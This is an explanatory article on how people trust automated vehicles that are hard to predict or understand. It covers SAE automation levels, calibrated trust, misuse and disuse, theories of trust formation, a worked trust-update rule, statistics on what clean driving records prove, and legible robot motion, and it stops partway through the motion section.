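# Trust in automated driving when the vehicle is hard to predict or to understand

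## What it means to trust an automated vehicle

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle continuously, either under a person's supervision or with nobody at the wheel. The systems on public roads range from driver assistance in private cars to robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Few people who depend on these systems know how the software works. Drivers still have to decide how closely to watch the system, passengers whether to get in the vehicle, and pedestrians whether to cross in front of it. Psychologists, engineers and traffic-safety researchers study these decisions as questions of trust.

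On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a child came out from behind a tall SUV in front of a driverless Waymo robotaxi. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it made contact. A passenger in such a car would feel the jolt before learning the reason for it, if they learned it at all. Tesla owners have described similar jolts with nothing in the road. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* (2022) reported complaints to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about cars that braked hard at highway speed without warning, often several times in one drive. NHTSA has since closed its investigation into the braking, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*.

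Trust, reliance and trustworthiness need separate names because braking for a hidden child and braking for nothing feel much the same to a passenger. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here the vehicle, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later researchers use this definition. Reliance is what the person does, such as switching the system on, looking away or not intervening. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. A hard stop for a hidden child may lower a passenger's trust although the car did the right thing. The passenger may still rely on the car because it is in the middle lane and there is nowhere to get out. Lee and See also describe the opposite case, in which an operator trusts a system but leaves it off because there is no time to engage it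 or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

### What each level asks of the person

Engineers and regulators classify driving systems on a scale from level 0 to level 5. The standard reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, the engineering body that maintains the scale. Levels 2, 3 and 4 raise most of the questions about trust.

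At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout, because the system cannot recognise or respond to every event. A driver who stops watching is neglecting the role but is still the driver under SAE's scheme. NHTSA's public guide, *Levels of Automation*, describes the driver's duty as "You drive, you monitor." Manufacturers can enforce this duty with driver monitoring, which uses cameras or sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

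At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and situations its maker designed it for. SAE's example is slow, stop-and-go freeway traffic. The driver may look away but must resume control when asked, which is called the takeover. The driver must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request.

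At Level 4, high automation, the system needs no human driver within the conditions it is designed for. If a component fails or those conditions are about to end and nobody responds, the system brings the car to a safe state, for instance by pulling over. Anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. Robotaxis work at this level.

The levels of automation describe how a manufacturer has divided the work between person and machine and do not rank the quality of the system. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer than the Level 4 shuttles that have run for decades on closed tracks at airports. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may need constant supervision on one road and none on the next. An observer cannot tell the level by watching the car drive, because it depends on the manufacturer's design and instructions.

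A supervising driver's trust affects how closely they watch the vehicle, and a watchful driver can correct its mistakes. A robotaxi passenger cannot, and makes the main decision, whether to ride, before the trip starts. In their review *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) conclude that too much trust is the serious safety problem at the lower levels of automation, while at Levels 4 and 5 the more likely and less serious problem is that people trust the vehicles too little and don't use them. That seems right for passengers but less so for pedestrians, who can trust a Level 4 car too much by stepping out when it is not going to stop. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that road users outside the vehicle often have no established relationship with it. They did not choose the vehicle and may encounter it only once, for a few seconds.

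A voter may never encounter an automated vehicle but still has to judge whether companies and regulators should let such vehicles onto the roads. In the United States, much of the evidence comes from the companies. According to NHTSA, manufacturers test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* reports that manufacturers also disagree about design standards for the newer technologies, which makes it hard to evaluate them all in the same way.

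### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Walker and colleagues give the example of a driver who expects a takeover request soon and gets ready before it comes. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. A driver overtrusts lane centring if they have used it only on wide motorway curves and assume it will handle a tight bend equally well. Distrust falls short of what the system can do, as when a passenger sits braced for a crash through every ride in a robotaxi that drives safely and obeys the law.

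Misuse and disuse are the corresponding failures of behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley defined both terms in 1997 for automation in general. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, as when a driver answers a message on a tight bend. Disuse is leaving a system off when it would help, as when a driver in steady traffic refuses to use a reliable adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They also used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will then perform their part of it.

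Drivers' behaviour does not always match their trust in a system. A driver may know that a Level 2 system misses things and text anyway because the message is urgent, which is misuse without overtrust. It is also not always clear to an observer whether a driver's caution is a mistake. In a complaint filed with NHTSA in June 2025 and reproduced on vindecoder.site as *NHTSA ODI #11667272* (2025), the owner of a new Tesla Model Y described three sudden stops within 35 miles on an empty highway and wrote that the household was now too worried to use the system near other traffic. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and false braking seems similar. But if the owner's account is accurate and the car did brake that often for no reason, leaving the system off near other cars is calibrated distrust.

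Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who trusts a car equally in sunshine and in heavy rain, although it performs much worse in the rain, has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, so a driver can trust the car to keep its distance but not to change lanes. Overall calibration is hard to measure because attitudes on a questionnaire and error rates on the road have no common unit. Walker and colleagues accept that researchers mostly judge the match instead of measuring it, but they firmly maintain that studies are wrong to aim for as much trust as possible regardless of what the system can do.

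### Hard to predict and hard to understand

Trust is difficult to calibrate when a vehicle is unpredictable or opaque, and a vehicle can be one without the other. Predictability is how well a person can foresee the vehicle's next trajectory, meaning its path and its speed along that path. A car that stays in its lane but slows at odd moments is therefore still hard to predict. A system is opaque when the person relying on it cannot learn why it acts as it does or where it will fail.

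Suppose a car slows whenever someone beside the road seems about to cross. The rule is easy to understand, but a passenger who cannot see the pavement cannot predict when the car will next slow. Another car might slow at the same motorway bridge every morning. Its owner can soon predict this, but does not know whether the cause is a shadow, a map error or something in the road surface, and so cannot tell whether the car will also slow at the next bridge. The unexplained Tesla braking was hard both to predict and to understand.

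Opacity has at least three sources, one of which is an interface that shows little. The car may have a clear internal record that it braked for a cyclist, while the passenger's screen shows nothing about it. The Tesla investigation was partly about this problem. According to The Brake Report, NHTSA distinguished the unexpected braking from automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function that gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

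Another source is the driving model itself, when engineers have produced it by training on examples. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest method, behaviour cloning. Engineers collect $N$ recorded moments of human driving. For moment number $k$ they have the situation $x_k$ (sensor data, the car's own speed, the surroundings) and the action $u_k$ that the human took. A neural network $f_w$, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers $w$, proposes an action of its own for each situation, and a penalty $d$ grows with the gap between the two. Training adjusts $w$ to make the average penalty small:

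$$\text{average penalty} = \frac{d(f_w(x_1), u_1) + d(f_w(x_2), u_2) + \dots + d(f_w(x_N), u_N)}{N}$$

The formula has no term for the reason behind an action. If the human braked for a ball rolling into the street, training rewards the network for braking too, whether it responded to the ball, the parked cars or some pattern that no person would notice. The engineers can inspect every number in $w$ and still not be able to tell which it was.

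How much this matters depends on the system's design. A modular system divides the work among separate parts. Perception turns camera images and laser scans into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning chooses a trajectory that keeps clear of them. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) gives an example of what can pass between the parts. The software marks points on a pedestrian's head and limbs, then uses them to estimate whether the person means to cross. If the vehicle stops needlessly, an engineer can check these intermediate results to see whether perception detected a pedestrian who wasn't there, prediction wrongly placed a real one in the road, or planning was too cautious.

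In an end-to-end system, engineers train a single network on the whole task, from sensor data to steering and braking commands or to a planned path. No stage has to produce a list of objects that a person could check. The attraction is that no information gets lost between separate parts. Waymo's account of pose estimation gives an example of such a loss in modular designs. Earlier systems put a plain box around each pedestrian, which did not show whether the person was standing or sitting, so the later stages could not use that information. The two designs differ in opacity only by degree, because the modules are often learned networks too, and engineers can train an end-to-end network to display intermediate results alongside its commands. Even then, a plausible explanation does not prove that the vehicle drives well. Feng warns that wording generated by a language model can change people's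 confidence in a vehicle even when its competence stays the same.

The remaining source of difficulty is the company. A robotaxi firm may know how often its cars brake unnecessarily and not publish the figures. It may also employ remote assistants, a role that SAE's standard recognises for driverless vehicles, to help when a car meets something it cannot resolve. A passenger whose car hesitates at a blocked lane and then drives round cannot tell whether the software or a remote assistant found the way. Unless the company publishes how often its staff step in, outsiders cannot tell how much of the good performance is due to the software. Even voluntary disclosure does not fully remove the difficulty. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said, as Boing Boing quoted it, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo describes the model behind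 that figure as peer-reviewed, but it is still the company's own model, applied to a collision involving its own car.

A better screen would help with only the first of these three problems. Voters would learn a good deal from published data on remote assistance, but it would be almost no help to a passenger trying to understand a hard stop as it happens.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They most often measure it with a questionnaire, either a validated scale with many items or a single rating. They also track gaze, on the reasoning that a driver who trusts the system will check the road less often, and some record skin conductance as a sign of arousal. They count and time takeovers, and log whether people switch the system on, where, and for how long.

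Different measures of trust sometimes agree. Walker and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relation between drivers' trust ratings and how often they monitored the automation. In other cases the measures may disagree, because questionnaires record an attitude, while gaze, takeovers and use are behaviours that also depend on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own driving. A driver who takes the wheel back may distrust the system or may just want to take the next exit. The measures may also cover different things, as when someone gives the car a high overall rating but still takes over before every merge. Researchers also disagree about the questionnaire scales. Some treat distrust as a separate dimension, while Walker and colleagues lean towards the view that it is the low end of a single dimension, and that a second one appears because people answer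 negatively worded items differently.

Feng describes a scene in which several measures fail at once. A Level 3 car nearing unfamiliar roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they did as asked. The words may express trust in the car, politeness or readiness to drive. A person can be happy to delegate but unable to resume control, or can distrust the system but be capable of taking over.

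A high trust score does not show whether a driver's trust is well calibrated. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their questionnaire scores rose steeply after the first session, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. The drivers also tended to forget limitations that the manual described but that they never encountered on the route, so they could have overtrusted the system in those situations even though their scores stayed steady.

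## Theories of how trust forms and why it is hard to calibrate

Theories of trust in automation try to explain what people base their trust on and how that trust changes with use, as it did for the drivers Beggiato and colleagues followed. Most of these theories began as accounts of trust between people, in couples or at work. They fit cars imperfectly because a car, unlike the company that built it, has no motives.

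### What people base their trust on

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who studied people operating simulated industrial plants. Muir expected trust in machines to grow from predictability to dependability to faith, three terms she took from work on close relationships by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. Predictability is how well one can anticipate what the partner will do. Dependability is consistency, which people read as a sign of what the partner is like. Faith is the general judgement that one can rely on the partner, including in new situations. A driver would first learn when the car tends to slow, then conclude that it behaves steadily, and eventually rely on it on roads where they had never used it.

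Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the scheme with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, whose pumps operators could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A car that brakes harmlessly for nothing on an empty road would presumably lower trust in the same way. However, the operators, who had read a description of what the automation was for, went through the stages in reverse order, starting with faith and moving on to dependability and then predictability.

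*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) repeated the pasteuriser experiment with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and tried the same scheme on drivers using partial automation in a simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust at every stage, which fits neither order. The studies may disagree partly because of their questionnaires, since someone asked to rate a pump's predictability and then its dependability may not see much difference between the two.

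Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman wrote about trust between people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Unlike Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude, they treat it as an intention. Their definition fits a robotaxi passenger, who has no control to give up, better than a supervising driver. In their model, people judge the other party's ability (its skills in the relevant area), benevolence (how far its motives match their own interests) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept).

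Li, Yu and Lu (2026) have since applied this scheme to vehicles directly in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, which considers a truck with a human driver leading one or more automated trucks. An automated truck shows ability by braking smoothly and holding its lane. It shows benevolence by keeping a safe gap and letting other vehicles merge, and integrity by obeying traffic law, signalling and behaving predictably. The term "benevolence" is a stretch, because the truck leaves room for a merging car only because engineers chose that behaviour, so any goodwill is theirs. Similarly, a passenger who wonders whether a robotaxi would cut a safety margin to save time is really wondering whether the company would.

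Lee and See avoid the problem by describing kinds of information instead of virtues. Performance information is about what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process information is about how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information is about why its designers built it and what they meant it for. After a hard stop, a passenger knows something about the car's performance, but would need process information to know why it stopped and purpose information to know whether its designers intended it to stop for such things.

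People also infer one kind of information from another. A passenger who sees a car slow beside parked vans may conclude that its software allows for hidden pedestrians, and therefore that the company puts caution ahead of speed. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict, as when a company advertises caution but its cars cut in front of others. Trust based on only one kind of information is also more fragile than trust based on several. A driver who knows only that the car has performed well has little other reason to trust it after it makes a mistake.

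Lee and See argue that trust follows whatever information is available, in whatever order it arrives, rather than developing in Muir's stages. A new owner who has read the brochure knows the car's purpose before seeing it perform. Someone who has watched robotaxis pass the house for a year before hailing one has seen a lot of their performance but may know little else about them. Lee and See's view seems more plausible than any fixed sequence, but it is also harder to refute because almost any order would be consistent with it.

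Few drivers work this out deliberately. Lee and See describe trust as forming through careful analysis, judgements by category or reputation, and feeling, which they consider the strongest influence. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted the effect. A neighbour's confident remark about a brand of car might have a similar influence.

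Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 experimental studies, published between 2002 and 2013, and sorted the influences on trust by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as the weather, the manoeuvre and the driver's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation and the media, and the rest develops through use.

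Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability was constant. The result is surprising, and Lee and See suggest only tentatively that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Walker and colleagues find the line between situational and learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's scheme unclear, because drivers learn about a system from the situations in which they use it. They prefer to separate the expectations a driver brings to the car from the calibration that follows use.

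The four accounts place the same ingredients differently:

| Account | Predictability | Demonstrated ability | The organisation behind the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | The expected first stage of trust | Competence, the main basis of ratings in the pasteuriser experiments | Enters mainly through faith |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | No separate place; Li and colleagues put it under integrity | Ability | Benevolence and integrity |
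| Lee and See | Part of performance | Part of performance | Purpose, which reflects the designers' intentions |
| Hoff and Bashir | Learned during use | Learned during use | Reputation, before first use |

Predictability and ability are worth distinguishing, although Lee and See group them together. A car that reliably loses its lane on one bend is incompetent there but predictable, so a driver who knows the bend can take the wheel in time. If a more capable car loses its lane less often but on no particular bend, its driver can't anticipate the failure in this way and will find it harder to calibrate trust.

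### Right on average and wrong in the rain

Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust lying on the diagonal. When resolution is poor, trust changes little as capability changes, so the person's line is nearly flat and can match the diagonal at only one point.

A hypothetical car handles 99% of motorway exits in dry weather and 61% in heavy rain. A driver who takes equal numbers of exits in each condition and always expects the car to manage 80% is right on average, but trusts it too little in the dry and far too much in the rain. A questionnaire measuring only overall trust would show this driver as perfectly calibrated.

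Lee and See write that the specificity of trust can be functional or temporal. In the pasteuriser experiments, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. It is harder for drivers to judge each function separately, because two functions that look separate on the dashboard may depend on the same camera. If lane centring fails in low sun, a driver who cannot see how the system works cannot tell whether automatic braking has the same weakness.

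Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in the automation's capability. A driver with high temporal specificity becomes more watchful when rain starts and relaxes when it stops. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay. With such a delay, the driver is still relaxed when the car enters a storm and stays tense long after it leaves, so reliance fluctuates without matching the conditions.

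### A rule for how trust rises and falls

An invented rule helps show how experience could build trust and undo it. Let $T$ be a driver's trust in the car, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It changes after each drive:

$$\text{after a good drive: } T_{\text{new}} = T + a(1-T) \qquad \text{after a failure: } T_{\text{new}} = T - bT$$

Under this rule, a good drive raises trust by a fraction $a$ of the gap between current and complete trust, and a failure lowers trust by a fraction $b$ of its current level. $b$ is larger than $a$ because Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how far people trust it.

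Suppose the driver's trust starts at $T = 0.5$, with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.4$, which are also invented values. After 20 good drives, the gap to full trust shrinks to $0.5 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.18, so trust is about 0.82. One failure multiplies trust by 0.6, reducing it to 0.49. Twenty more good drives return it to 0.82, so with these values a single failure cancels about 20 good drives.

If the car fails on a fixed share $p$ of drives, average trust settles where the gains and losses balance:

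$$T^* = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p) + bp}$$

If $a$ and $b$ were equal, this would reduce to $1-p$, the share of drives that go well. With the values above, trust in a car that fails on one drive in ten settles at about 0.53. That need not be a mistake, since the harm from one failure can far outweigh the benefit of nine good drives. But a driver with a different $a$ or $b$ would settle at a different level of trust in the same car, even after a great deal of experience.

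The rule also assumes that the driver keeps using the system. Suppose one driver switches it on only when $T$ is above 0.5. The failure leaves trust at 0.49, so the driver stops using the system and has no more good drives to rebuild trust. A second driver, whose threshold is 0.45, keeps using it, and that driver's trust is back at 0.82 after 20 drives. Lee and See describe the same kind of split among operators, in which small initial differences lead some people to fully automatic control and others to fully manual control. This split may also explain why trust sometimes fails to recover after a machine has improved, since people who have gone back to manual control don't see the improvement.

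High trust also distorts the evidence drivers get about a car. Drivers who trust a car watch it less, so they miss some of its mistakes and count those drives as good ones. In experiments that Lee and See review, people monitoring highly reliable automation alongside other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern as novices. Lee and See also report that Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, defended such behaviour. Checking takes effort, so a person who weighs that effort against the chance of a failure may reasonably check less often and miss some. This defence holds only if the person has a fair idea of that chance, and a driver who looks away is not gathering the evidence needed to estimate it.

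### How the rule compares with fitted models

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a rule of this general kind to 16 people, aged 19 to 31, in a driving simulator. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, and participants could switch it on and off as they liked. The route included roadworks where vehicles had to merge left. At intersections along the way the simulation paused, and participants rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. For trust, the equation was

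$$T_{k+1} = \alpha T_k + \beta d_k + \gamma$$

where $k$ counts seconds and $d_k$ is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The constant $\alpha$ is the share of current trust that carries over to the next second, $\beta$ is the effect of roadworks, and $\gamma$ is a steady drift. (The paper uses Roman letters; the Greek ones avoid a clash with $a$ and $b$.) The model has the automation on whenever trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

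The invented rule can be written in nearly the same form. After a good drive the new trust is $0.95T + 0.05$, and after a failure it is $0.6T$. The share of trust that carries over therefore drops from 0.95 to 0.6 after a failure, whereas in the fitted model it never changes. Jeevanandam and Jain found $\alpha$ close to 1 for the participants whom their model described well, meaning that trust changed slowly from second to second. The average $\beta$ for trust was negative, so trust tended to fall in the roadworks. The automation could complete the whole route without error, but nobody had told the participants this. Under the invented rule every drive would count as good, and trust could only rise. Drivers seem to react to how difficult the scene looks as well as to what the car does.

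The model fitted all three ratings to within a tenth of the scale for 9 of the 16 participants. For 13 participants, it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on, but for three of those 13 it predicted no switches at all. In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half, using the seven participants it had described best. It predicted reliance correctly more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 36% and 41% of the time for the two worst. Because the automation never failed, the study cannot show whether a failure lowers trust more than a good drive raises it.

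Older work on the pasteuriser did include failures. According to Lee and See, an equation in which the effect of a fault fades over time explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. The largest drop in trust came immediately and some further loss followed, whereas the invented rule applies the whole loss in a single step. Li and colleagues model trust in both directions between the lead driver and an automated truck. The truck scores how consistently the human drives and sets its following distance to match, and the human reacts to that distance. In their simulations, confidence can spiral upward or downward, but they have not fitted the model to driver data, and whether such spirals occur on the road still has to be tested.

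None of these models gives a value of $a$ or $b$ for ordinary drivers, and experiments are needed to find how far trust recovers after a failure. The rule counts drives and treats every good drive as equally informative. It is useful mainly because it shows this weakness, which better estimates of $a$ and $b$ would not remove.

### What 500 good drives leave out

Imagine a car that fails one time in three in one particular scene, such as a traffic officer waving vehicles through a red light in low sun. A driver meets this scene once in 5,000 drives. (These numbers are invented as well.) The chance of not meeting it in 500 drives, about a year of commuting, is

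$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.905$$

Out of 1,000 drivers who each make 500 drives, about 905 will never encounter the scene, about 62 will encounter it and see the car handle it, and about 33 will see the car fail. So nearly two in three of the drivers who encounter the scene will be falsely reassured.

The car fails in the scene with the officer at the red light on one in 15,000 drives. A driver who concludes that it hardly ever fails is right on average. But the chance of failure is one in three when the car meets the officer, so a driver who still assumes one in 15,000 underestimates the risk by a factor of 5,000. The updating rule does not prevent this error. With the invented values, trust passes 0.99 within 100 good drives, even if none of them included anything difficult.

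Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure drivers' experience by the range of situations they have met rather than by time or distance, though they admit that there is no agreed definition of a single situation from the driver's point of view. Drivers learn even less from experience when they do not know why the system fails. If the car has difficulty with the angle of the sun, a driver who has seen it handle three officers on cloudy days has learned nothing relevant, but has good reason to think they have. A driver who knew the cause could recognise the danger in an unfamiliar scene, but without that knowledge drivers can only compare scenes by how they look to a human.

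City traffic contains many rare scenes. Suppose there are 100, each as rare as the officer in low sun and each with the same one-in-three chance of failure. In 500 drives, a driver would meet about ten of these scenes and see about three failures, usually each in a different scene. The driver would have a fair idea of how often the car fails but little idea of where it will fail next, because the three incidents are unrelated and unexplained. The only safe response is to watch all the time, which removes much of the benefit of the system.

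### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a record with no failures in it, known as the rule of three. If there are no failures in $n$ independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To see why, suppose that the true rate is $p$. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20:

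$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 clean drives the limit is 0.006, or one failure in about 167 drives. The driver's experience cannot rule out failure rates lower than that. A driver would need 45,000 clean drives, or 90 years at 500 a year, to show that the car fails less than once in 15,000 drives. For a scene the driver has never met, $n$ is zero and the record sets no limit.

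Companies can pool the miles of a whole fleet, but the same arithmetic applies to much rarer events. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles were at least as safe by that measure. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the vehicles' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

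Estimating how often less serious outcomes occur takes far fewer miles because they are more common. For injuries, which Kalra and Paddock put at 77 per 100 million miles, the equivalent distance is about 3.9 million miles, so robotaxi companies can already compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. A low injury rate is only suggestive evidence of a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes. Even a fleet with an excellent overall record may have encountered a particular rare scene only a few times.

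### When the software or the setting changes

All these calculations assume that every drive tests the same system, which is no longer true once the software is updated. Feng points out that an update can alter a vehicle's competence, and that what the driver and the car have learned about each other on familiar trips may then mislead them both. If the company changes the driving software every month, a driver who makes 500 drives a year makes only about 42 with each version. Alone, 42 drives without a failure put an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate. Earlier drives are still informative if the new version is much like the old one, but the driver cannot judge how similar the versions are.

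An update may also fix the fault that made a driver distrust the car. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation returns to its former capability, from chronic ones, such as software bugs, which persist until someone corrects them. Operators can learn to work around a chronic fault once they understand it. A car owner who has learned to take over before a certain bridge may keep doing so for years after the fault is fixed, which does little harm. It is more dangerous if an update makes the car worse at a junction where the owner has learned not to intervene.

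A car's record in one setting may also not carry over to another. Five hundred dry commutes are weak evidence of how it will handle snow, and a robotaxi company's record in a city with wide, straight streets is only partial evidence of how its cars will handle narrow streets and double parking. Drivers also respond differently to errors in different settings. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of their own knowledge, than in an unfamiliar one. The same mistake by the same car could therefore lead a confident driver to take over and a less confident one to keep relying on the car in a place they know less well.

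### Whether trust is one thing

A sceptic might doubt that a "trust" score measures anything definite, because respondents may be thinking of the car's skill, the company's honesty, their fear of a crash or a general liking for gadgets, and the questionnaire adds these up as if they were one quantity. Feng accepts part of this criticism, noting that a single rating can hide the fact that someone welcomes a car's route advice but would not let it attempt a difficult manoeuvre. The sceptic might also argue that researchers should study reliance instead of trust, because they can observe reliance and it is what causes crashes.

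There is some evidence on the sceptic's side. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. In Jeevanandam and Jain's fitted models, perceived risk alone accounted for the switches in reliance of three participants, and a trust score would have missed them. (The model was a poor match for one of the three.)

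Drivers may rely on automation for different reasons, and measuring reliance alone does not distinguish between them. The remedy depends on the reason. Telling drivers about the system's limits might help one who looks away out of overtrust, but probably not one who knows the limits and texts anyway. Reliance also cannot be measured in people who have never used an automated vehicle, including most of the voters and pedestrians whose views matter.

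There is also evidence that trust ratings measure something separate from self-confidence and from how often people delegate. In Lee and Moray's experiments, operators' trust was specific to a particular controller and independent of their confidence in their own ability. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to a machine and others to a human colleague, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when people thought they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed colleague, the decision also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared, and a count of delegations alone would not have revealed this difference.

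Sceptics are right to criticise the single overall trust score, but researchers can respond by asking better questions. Walker and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which kind of trust they mean and in which system, and measure behaviour alongside it. Researchers could also test how finely they need to divide trust. Feng suggests varying the quality of a car's advice and the quality of its driving separately. If better route advice made people more willing to let the car drive, they would be basing their trust in its driving on something unrelated to how well it drives. If it did not, a single score would be averaging two separate attitudes.

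## Experiments on how the vehicle moves

A car's movement is often the only evidence a pedestrian has of what it will do next, and passengers can feel it even with their eyes shut. In Lee and See's terms, movement is performance information. Experimenters can vary it while keeping the car, the route and the instructions the same, so it is one of the easier influences on trust to isolate. These experimenters took much of their vocabulary from robotics, where engineers needed robot arms to move in ways that a person working beside them could follow.

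### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility are separate properties of motion and often conflict, although roboticists had often assumed that a robot which moves as people expect also makes its intentions clear. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People scribble in a diary and write more carefully for someone else, so a friend who opened the diary would not expect neat handwriting.

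The two properties coincide when the movement fits only one goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a robot in a corridor, where setting off efficiently towards one end already rules out the other end as the goal. The properties conflict when the efficient routes to two goals begin the same way.

If a car in the middle lane of a motorway is about to move left after passing a lorry, the efficient way is to hold the centre of its lane until the gap arrives and then cross smoothly. A passenger who knows the plan expects this, but a driver coming up in the left lane cannot tell from it whether the car will change lanes. If the car moves half a metre towards the line several seconds early, that driver can guess that it will change lanes, but the passenger may mistake the drift for poor lane keeping.

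Dragan and Srinivasa model such guesses by giving every path a cost, such as its length, and assuming that observers find costlier paths exponentially less likely. Let $c_G$ be the extra cost that the movement so far would have added to a trip to goal $G$. If the observer starts with no preference among the goals, and one counts only the cheapest way of finishing each trip, then

$$P(G \mid \text{movement so far}) = \frac{e^{-c_G}}{\text{sum of } e^{-c} \text{ over all possible goals}}$$

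While the car holds its lane, the extra cost is zero for both goals, so the driver behind gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early drift has an extra cost of 0.2 if the car is changing lanes and 1.5 if it is staying, since it would then have to drift back. The driver's probability for a lane change rises to $e^{-0.2}/(e^{-0.2}+e^{-1.5})$, or about 79%. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as $e^{-\text{cost}}$. If cost is measured relative to the lowest-cost path, the manoeuvre's predictability score for the passenger falls from 1 to about 0.82.

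Researchers score the legibility of a whole trajectory by averaging the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over its duration $T$, with a weight $f(t)$ that favours early moments. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{movement up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

A car whose goal becomes clear only in the last second gets a low score, even though everyone knows the goal by the end.

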